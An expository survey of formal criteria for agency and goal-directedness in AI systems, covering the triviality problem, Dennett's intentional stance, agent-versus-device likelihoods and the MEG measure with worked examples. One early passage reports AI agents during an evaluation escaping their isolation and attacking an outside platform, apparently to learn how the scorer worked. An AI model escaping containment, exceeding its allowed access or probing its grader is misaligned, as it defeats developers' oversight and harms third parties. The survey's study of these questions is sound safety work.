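# Formal criteria for identifying agents and goal-directed behaviour in AI systems before training

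## What a criterion of agency must decide, and when

An agent is a system that acts in order to bring about outcomes. Most people would say that a human is an agent and a stone is not. It is harder to classify thermostats, chess programs, and the AI systems that now browse the web, write software and carry out long projects with little supervision. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed formal criteria of agency, which are exact conditions for a system to count as an agent, either outright or to some degree. These criteria give different results for some systems, and none is generally accepted.

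Much of the current interest in criteria of agency comes from AI safety, where people often need to assess a system that does not exist yet. A developer has chosen a training design, which consists of an architecture, training data, an objective, a training environment and a learning algorithm. Before paying to run the training, the developer wants to know whether it will produce an agent and, if so, what that agent will pursue.

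### A cart in a corridor

In a toy example, a cart stands in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 3. At each step the cart tries to move left or right. It succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise stays where it is. The corridor and the dock are the cart's environment. The standard mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the three cells), a set of actions (left and right), a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward (here one point for reaching the dock). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the cart's earlier route makes no difference.

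A policy is the rule that gives the cart's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each situation it observes. From cell 1, the cart reaches the dock within three moves with probability 0.97 if its policy is to always drive right, and with probability 0.33 if its policy is to toss a coin at every step. Real systems rarely observe the full state of the world, so *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lets the policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ depend on the history $h$ of everything the system has observed and done.

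A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the system pursues. If an outcome is a whole run $\tau$ of the cart, one candidate is $u(\tau) = 1$ when the cart reaches the dock and 0 when it does not. The best policy for a given $u$ is the one with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[u(\tau)]$$

Training starts the cart with an arbitrary policy, lets it drive, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions that led to reward become more likely. When the developer stops adjusting the parameters, the policy is frozen. The cart still reacts to where it is, but its rule for reacting no longer changes.

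The developer specifies in advance the numerical reward that the learning algorithm uses, but nobody specifies the utility function, which describes what the finished system pursues. If the dock were always at the right-hand end during training, a cart that always drove right would earn full reward, and its record would fit "reach the dock" and "go right" equally well. Levine warns that systems trained on a reward often do not adopt it as their effective utility function, and lists a theory that could predict that function from the training pipeline among the advances AI safety still needs.

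### What people classify, and on what evidence

People apply the word "agent" to the training design, the training process and the trained system, and one of these can be an agent when another is not. The design is code and documents, which do nothing by themselves, so calling it agentic means predicting that the trained system will be an agent. The training process is directed, because the learning algorithm keeps changing parameters towards higher reward. But it can produce a cart that has no goal and merely looks up "right" in a table of three entries, or a system with goals that the developer never specified. An argument about the direction of the training process is therefore only indirect evidence about the trained system.

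The available evidence depends on when the criterion is applied. Before training, the developer can consult the design documents, train a small version of the system, or work out what the best policy in the environment would do. The figure of 0.97 above came from this last method and required no training. No one can watch the full system behave or examine its internals until after training.

Harm can occur while developers wait for that last kind of evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, during evaluation, the stage at which developers hope to catch such behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes about 1,200 agents that had found a way round their intended isolation from one another. About 700 of them joined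 the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI did not know about this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

A yes-or-no verdict would have helped little here, because OpenAI already knew it had built these systems to act on their own. It lacked information about what they would pursue. METR has since called for investigations into how the "motives" behind such incidents arise from training and deployment conditions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Developers face the same question before training.

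### Theories and tests

A "definition of agency" can mean either a theory or a practical test. A theory of agency is an account of what makes something an agent, whether or not anyone can check it in practice. A practical test is a procedure for classifying a given system, with stated inputs, resource requirements and error rates. A before-training test is a practical test that uses only the training design and whatever the developer can learn without training the full system.

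*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) uses a test with almost no theory behind it. The index documents the most widely used AI agents. It calls existing definitions "nebulous" and does not choose among them. Its checklist covers autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with the environment and generality, with concrete thresholds for some parts. A system must reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to run an outside program) on its own, working from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. It must also have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools. These criteria, along with conditions on impact and availability, reduced 95 candidates to 30 products.

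Most readers could apply the checklist easily. But nothing explains why the threshold is three calls rather than two, and nobody can state the checklist's error rate, because there is no independent standard for which systems are agents. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), used a different list of characteristics. Both editions describe systems that developers had already built or announced, which is reasonable for a catalogue but doesn't help someone who has only a training design.

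Levine discusses another such measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete on about half its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. By May 2026, the time horizon had reached about sixteen hours on a suite of software tasks. It measures something that rises with agency, but it doesn't define what a goal is.

At the other extreme, some definitions come with no procedure for applying them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates courses of action dynamically, with bounded resources, in an incompletely specified environment that includes humans. This definition separates today's AI agents from older software fairly well, but it uses the term "goal-directed", so anyone applying it still needs a criterion for goal-directedness.

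### The triviality problem

The obvious criterion is that a system is goal-directed if it maximises some utility function. It fails, because everything does.

Suppose the same cart now has perfect wheels and makes two moves, each left or right, so it has four possible action sequences. Faulty wiring makes it go left and then right, whatever happens. We can define a utility function that assigns one point to "left" on the first move and one point to "right" on the second.

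| Sequence | Utility |
|---|---|
| left, right | 2 |
| left, left | 1 |
| right, right | 1 |
| right, left | 0 |

The broken cart gets the highest possible score, so it is a perfect utility maximiser. The construction is general. For any policy $\pi$ that picks a definite action after each history $h$, set

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

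Over $N$ moves the policy collects $N$ points, and any run that departs from it collects fewer. A cart that chooses its moves by tossing coins is also optimal if every outcome has the same utility, because every policy is then optimal.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to challenge a common argument that a sufficiently capable AI, having removed its inconsistencies, must be a goal-directed maximiser. The argument relies on coherence theorems, the best known of which is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theorem concerns a person's preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose these preferences satisfy four axioms: any two lotteries are comparable (completeness); preferences never run in a circle (transitivity); small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals (continuity); and mixing both lotteries with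 the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference unchanged (independence). Then there is a function $u$ such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected $u$. Shah argued that the conclusion about AI is empty if an "outcome" can be an entire history, including actions, because the twitching of a broken machine then maximises expected utility too.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the underlying observation before Shah, but disputes his conclusion. As its title indicates, it holds that coherence arguments imply at least a pressure towards goals. Levine describes one such pressure. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each trade round the cycle and end up poorer, so competition may over time select for agents that behave like maximisers of something. This seems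 right, but the selection depends on an environment that measures success in money or reward and removes agents that do badly. The theorem does not show that an agent is in such an environment. Whether a particular AI system faces such selection, and for which outcomes, depends on its training design.

Every definition of agency needs a way to avoid the triviality problem. Some researchers restrict the utility functions they consider, for instance to those that depend only on the state of the world, not on the actions that led to it. Others require that a goal predict the behaviour better than some rival explanation does, or that the system act differently when its actions have different effects. Still others look for a mechanism inside the system that represents a goal and searches for ways to reach it.

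Ruling out trivial utility functions does not reveal which goal a system has. A cart that drives right may be seeking the dock with an accurate map, or avoiding the dock with a map that wrongly places it on the left. Levine notes that, in general, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

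### Feedback and the intentional stance

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave an early scientific account of purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, despite its orderly motion and useful function, because it moves towards no final condition, and neither does a gun, because the goal belongs to whoever fires it.

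The torpedo differs because it uses negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct its course according to the remaining error. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. They were less consistent about purpose in general, writing that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback but also allowing for purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast to be corrected on the way. They conceded that their definition of purpose was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

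The narrower notion is much easier to check, because one can move the target and see whether the torpedo turns. An engineer could even answer from the blueprint, before anyone built the torpedo, because someone had to design the feedback loop. An engineer can't do this with a neural network, because its design specifies how the parameters will change during training but not whether they will end up implementing such a loop.

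The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his criterion on prediction rather than mechanism. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what an object will do. The physical stance uses the object's physical constitution and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the object will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense, and no further fact is needed to make it one.

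Dennett anticipated the triviality problem with the example of a lectern. The lectern could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett rules the lectern out because observers already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to fit, so treating it as an agent adds no predictive power.

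One objection to that answer is that it seems to make agency depend on how ignorant the observer is. A clever enough engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs and desires to it, and Martians with perfect physics could predict people the same way. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares, yet fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then works is an objective matter. The theory is persuasive, but it is incomplete as a test because Dennett does not say how to measure predictive success or how much is enough.

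A more recent objection applies to any criterion based on outward behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls such accounts circular because, if behaviour is the only ground for inferring agency, it becomes the marker of agency, and a good mimic passes. Dennett's example of a thermostat partly answers this objection. The control unit of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it also had vision, some knowledge of geography and the task of buying its own fuel, its internal organisation would fit far fewer other roles. Success at predicting a system's rich and varied behaviour is therefore considerable evidence about its internal organisation. But this evidence requires a large and varied record of behaviour, and a developer has no record at all before training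 the system.

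## Agents as systems whose behaviour is best predicted by a goal

Applying Dennett's criterion to a particular system requires a measure of predictive success, and two papers provide one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than a mechanism that only reacts to its inputs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does.

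### The case for prediction

The main reason to use prediction as the criterion is that people who ask whether a system is an agent usually want to know what it will do. If a developer can reliably predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues some goal, the developer should plan for that goal, whether or not the system has anything like a human desire. People already treat AI agents this way. Levine observes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

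Assuming a goal also lets an observer predict a lot from very little information. Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a human and one of his Martian physicists. A woman answers the telephone and says that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and that he should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. Even when the intentional stance doesn't predict one specific action, it narrows the options. A chess position typically allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have anything to recommend them.

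In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses an idea from information theory to make precise his claim that such patterns are objective. One example is a picture of 900 dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, in which a printer has flipped some dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the blocks and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits if there aren't too many exceptions. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

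Dennett then applies this to a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, but one who recognises that it is playing chess can work out the likely move in their head. Dennett accepts that this shortcut sometimes fails, because the program may play badly. In his view, a simple description with many exceptions and a complicated one with few can both capture real patterns, and which is preferable depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation each description requires.

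The negative log likelihood measures how well a model predicts behaviour. If a model assigns probability $p$ to a sequence of actions, the negative log likelihood is $-\ln p$, and an efficient code based on that model can record the sequence in about $-\ln p$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower value means both a better prediction and a shorter description, so one can test the intentional stance by comparing the negative log likelihood of a goal-based model with that of a rival model.

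### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare goal-based descriptions of systems with mechanical ones, using three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground leaves the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting only to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So on this account a purely reactive system can be an agent.

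Formally, the system receives inputs $x$ and returns outputs $y$ over $T$ steps. A device is any function $d$ that gives the probabilities of the next output from the history so far. The observer doesn't know which device they might be watching, so they take a weighted average over all the candidates, called a mixture:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} w_d \, d(y \mid x)$$

Here $w_d$ is the prior weight of device $d$, meaning the probability the observer gives it before seeing any behaviour.

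The agent mixture relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and learns behaviour that earns it. Many rewards always fit the behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, so Bayesian versions of the inverse method give each candidate a probability. Researchers normally use the method to infer which goal a system has, assuming it has one. Orseau and colleagues instead add up the probabilities over all the goals to find how likely the behaviour would be if the system were an agent of any kind.

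For each utility function $u$, they work out the best actions in the environment. They assume that the agent takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$, and then average over all values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. This gives a likelihood $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ for each goal, and a mixture over goals:

$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_{u} w_u \, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

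When exactly one action is best at every step and the system always takes it, $\pi_u$ is $1/(T+1)$. After twenty such moves, the likelihood is 1/21. A system choosing at random among four directions would make the same twenty moves with a probability of less than one in a trillion.

Finally, Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" equal prior probabilities of one half. These cancel in Bayes' rule, so that

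$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

One test of this uses a triangle that moves in four directions through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its last move, which makes 24 possible situations and about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. The device model starts by giving all four directions equal probability in each situation, then raises the probability of a direction each time the triangle takes it in that situation. The agent model has a complete map and four possible goals, one per balloon.

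| Behaviour | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Changing goal on the way, one goal assumed | 64.49 | 92.14 |
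| Changing goal on the way, changes allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 |

To turn a row into a probability, take the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon. Its likelihood is $e^{-18.16} \approx 1.30 \times 10^{-8}$ under the device mixture and $e^{-11.31} \approx 1.22 \times 10^{-5}$ under the agent mixture. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{1.22 \times 10^{-5}}{1.22 \times 10^{-5} + 1.30 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 0.999$$

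The same calculation gives a probability of about four in a billion that the circling triangle is an agent. The triangle that takes a long detour still counts as an agent, because it would be unlikely to reach the blue balloon by accident.

The result for random motion is less satisfactory. The formula gives "device" a probability of 0.92, even though a model that gave each direction a probability of one quarter would score $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$ nats, better than either mixture. The method allows only two answers, and a practical test would need a third for cases like this, where neither description captures a pattern.

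In the last two rows, the triangle follows the same trajectory, heading for one balloon and then switching to another. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the triangle is almost certainly a device. If the observer allows the goal to change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, it is almost certainly an agent. The second assumption seems better, since people change their minds too, and it adds at most $\ln(t+1)$ nats when no change occurs. But the verdict on the same behaviour reversed because the observer's assumption about agents changed. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of a mathematical research programme also inspired by Dennett, treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that a system can in general be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It contrasts this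 view with attempts to separate agents from non-agents empirically, which assume that each is a well-defined class.

### How the comparison avoids triviality

The previous section showed that every policy maximises some utility function. This causes no trouble in the gridworld, because the observer considers only four goals and can't invent one to fit the behaviour. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each utility function a weight of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is the length of its shortest description in bits. A utility function that rewards a broken cart for each move it makes has to list those moves, so it is about as long as a direct description of the cart. A goal has an advantage over a direct description only if it is much shorter than the behaviour it predicts. Dennett's lectern doesn't qualify as an agent for the same reason, since "it stays put" is no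 longer than "it wants to stay put".

This solution makes agents harder to distinguish from devices. If the device mixture contains every computer program, weighted by length, then some of those programs contain a planner that takes a goal and works out how to reach it. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding a planner of fixed length, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed the penalty for that length. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider also penalising devices for computing time. But the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything might now look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, for example $2^{-2\ell(u)}$. It's hard to see why two would be the right factor. The gridworld results don't depend on it, but whether a large neural network counts as an agent might.

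### Small choices and lucky accidents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) interprets this definition as saying that an objective lets one compress an agent's behaviour, and raises two objections. One concerns systems with very few possible behaviours. If a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its policy is already so short that no goal could shorten it.

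The formulas support Kenton and colleagues in the extreme case where circumstances never vary. Suppose a cart always faces the same situation and goes right all $n$ times. The device mixture gives this behaviour a probability of $1/(n+1)$, and so does an agent mixture whose goal lies to the right, so the probability of "agent" stays at one half however long anyone watches. But even slightly varied circumstances provide some evidence when a single goal covers them. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left ten times and on the right ten times, and always goes to it. A device description has to learn two separate reactions, so it gives this behaviour a probability of $1/11 \times 1/11 = 1/121$. A goal of getting the cheese gives it $1/21$, which makes the probability of "agent" about 0.85.

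Kenton and colleagues also object that a system can be optimal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water without trying to, so a definition that considers only what a system actually does could classify the rock as an agent. The rock seems a weak counterexample, because "it doesn't move" is an even simpler description than "it minimises the flow". The objection is stronger for a more complicated system whose behaviour happens to suit a goal in the one environment where people have watched it. Kenton and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

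### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming a given utility function than by assuming random action. MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness rather than the probability that a system belongs to a class.

The definition uses a causal influence diagram, a causal graph whose variables are marked as decisions, utilities or chance events. In the example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares with cheese on the left or the right, each with probability one half. The mouse sees the cheese's position (a chance event, $S$) and moves left or right (a decision, $D$). Whether it gets the cheese is $T$, and the utility $U$ is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

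To say that the mouse wants the cheese isn't yet to predict its behaviour, because it may be a clumsy mouse. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it, where entropy is the measure of randomness. Their reason is the principle of maximum entropy, which advises choosing the distribution that satisfies the known constraints and assumes as little else as possible. Together these policies form the maximum entropy policy set for $U$, written $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$. MEG is the score of whichever member of the set best predicts the actual policy $\pi$, minus the score of uniform guessing:

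$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available at decision $D$, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. An observer with only recorded runs can average over them instead of taking the expectation.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The policies in the set go towards the cheese with probability

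$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how rational the mouse is. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. Setting $\beta = \ln 2$ gives $2/(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.8$, which matches the mouse exactly. The average log probability of its moves is then $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Uniform guessing scores $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69.

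A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that makes the score negative when the policy does worse than chance, but they don't adopt it because they want to keep the measure simple.

### Three properties of the measure

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling a utility function, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged, because the two functions describe the same goal and have the same maximum entropy policy set. Maximum causal entropy, an earlier method in inverse reinforcement learning, lacks this property when a utility function is plugged in directly. Doubling the utility then makes the predicted behaviour more decisive. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, this improves the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018,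 even though the mouse and its goal are the same.

They also prove that MEG lies between zero and the sum of $\ln |\text{dom}(D)|$ over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum. The maximum grows with the number of decisions because a longer task can provide more evidence. Ten two-way choices allow a score of up to 6.9 nats and a hundred allow up to 69, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

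The remaining proposition is that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. If the mouse's moves make no difference to the weather, all its policies earn the same expected utility from sunshine, so the policy set contains only random action and the goal does not help predict the mouse's moves. This seems the right result for the weather, but it also means that a system can score zero because of its circumstances rather than its nature. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* points out that external factors may prevent a system from acting as it otherwise could.

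MEG avoids triviality by letting the observer exclude the system's own actions from what utility can depend on, rather than by penalising complicated utility functions as Orseau and colleagues do. For example, suppose the broken cart, which goes left and then right whatever happens, starts in the middle of its three cells. If utility can depend on the cart's moves, it scores the maximum of $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$ nats. If utility can depend only on the cell where the cart ends up, it scores at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because going right and then left ends in the same cell and the model has to assign both routes the same probability. This only partly prevents triviality, since the score returns to 1.39 if utility can depend on every cell the cart visits, which reveals its moves. MEG's score therefore depends heavily on the choice of variables. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*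 (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The two measures also use different baselines. Orseau and colleagues require a goal to predict behaviour better than a mechanical rule does, while MEG only requires it to predict better than chance. A thermostat that always switches the boiler correctly is a borderline case under the first measure but can get the maximum score on MEG. Comparing against chance makes MEG easier to calculate, but it drops the requirement that Dennett used to exclude the lectern.

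### When the goal is unknown

An observer often suspects that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in an unknown direction. They define MEG for a class of utility functions as the highest score of any function in the class. The class can include every function of some chosen target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are just three cases to consider: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

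They prove a theorem about intermediate goals in this setting. Suppose that decisions $D$ affect a distant target $T$ only through some nearer variable $S$. Then

$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \le \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

The proof turns any utility function over $T$ into one over $S$ by giving each value of $S$ the average utility of the results it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the nearer goal predicts the same behaviour as the distant one. An observer therefore needn't wait years for evidence of a long-term goal. If a system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, any goal-directedness towards next week can already be detected as goal-directedness towards tomorrow's state. But an observer can't tell from a high score whether the system values the nearer thing for itself or only as a means.

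### Calculating it

For a Markov decision process, MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm based on a soft version of planning. It works backwards from the last step, and calculates for each action $d$ in state $s$ the value

$$Q_t(d \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{d'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(d' \mid s')}\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The model policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t}$. This has the same form as the mouse's choice above, except that the values now include the future. MacDermott and colleagues prove that for each attainable expected utility there is exactly one maximum entropy policy and that it has this form, so only $\beta$ remains to be found.

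The slope of predictive accuracy with respect to $\beta$ is the expected utility of the observed policy minus that of the model policy. The algorithm raises $\beta$ when this difference is positive and lowers it when the difference is negative. Accuracy has a single peak in $\beta$, so this procedure finds the best value. For a perfect policy, $\beta$ grows without limit, but the score still converges.

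When the goal is unknown, the algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters along with $\beta$. This search may not find the best utility function, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it up one extra square. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

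One experiment used policies that act at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise optimally. The scores below are in nats. "Known utility" means the environment's reward, and "unknown utility" means the best function of the states that the search could find.

| $\epsilon$ | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
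| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. More surprisingly, a policy that is optimal nine times out of ten scores only 2.4 for the goal it was built to pursue, though some other utility function predicts it far better. This is probably because a few random steps near the cliff lose so much utility that the policy does only about as well as a much less competent system would, and MEG models it as one.

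The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-utility score decreases as the goal gets easier, because many policies do well at an easy task and success is then weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score does fall from one goal square to three, but it rises slightly at four. The unknown-utility score stays high throughout. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the actual reward does. So the best-predicting goal can be narrower than the one for which the policy is optimal, and someone who used the measure to recover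 a system's goal would get the wrong answer here. The first row also shows that the search for an unknown utility function gives only a lower bound, since the true reward scores 37.8 but the search averaged 34.3.

### Access, cost and competence

Computing MEG requires running various policies in the environment to see what they achieve, so recordings of the system's behaviour aren't enough. This is easy in a small simulated world and much harder for an AI system that works on the open internet. The calculation may also be intractable when there are many variables. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and describe them as preliminary.

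Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that should be cheaper. Every policy is optimal for some reward, but not for an equally large share of rewards. They therefore compare how likely a policy $\pi_0$ is to arise in two ways, by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, or by simply drawing a policy at random:

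$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart, which avoids calculating these probabilities directly. If the classifier gives $\pi_0$ a probability $p$ of coming from a reward, then $G = p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. They also use sparse rewards, which are near zero for most states or transitions, to favour simple goals.

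Xu and Rivera tested this on ten thousand random decision problems with ten states and four actions each. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies derived from rewards did so less often and passed through states with more exits. They also trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model, some on every token of the text and others on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier could largely distinguish these copies by their internal activations, even on a different dataset. This is weak evidence about goals, because the classifier may have detected traces of the training method unrelated to goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera concede that establishing the ground truth is hard.

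A low score on any such measure can also mean either that the system pursues the goal weakly or that it lacks skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared the moves of language model agents in grids with those of an optimal policy. Accuracy fell as the grids got larger, the obstacles denser and the goal more distant, but this could be because the agents lacked the skill for harder grids. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A system that is bad at measuring blocks but does its best to build a tall tower then counts as highly goal-directed.

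### Predicting behaviour in new situations

MEG describes behaviour only in the circumstances where someone has measured it. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. A different first move alone can lead them into different parts of the world, where different goals fit their behaviour. A goal may also predict well in one setting only because it coincides there with the system's real goal.

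This weakens the case for prediction, because people want to know a system's goals largely to anticipate what it will do in new environments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, investigate how far such prediction is possible under the most favourable conditions. They assume that the system maximises a utility function, that the observer knows which one, and that the system has learned exactly the effects of each of its actions in its training environment.

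Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise a patient's outcome, which also depends on blood pressure. Its developers consider using it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything anyone could have observed during training. In one, the new patients' average outcome is 0.8 with treatment 1 and 0.2 with treatment 0. In the other, it is 0.4 with treatment 1 and 0.8 with treatment 0. The system's choice depends on which model it has learned, and the developers can't tell which from its past behaviour.

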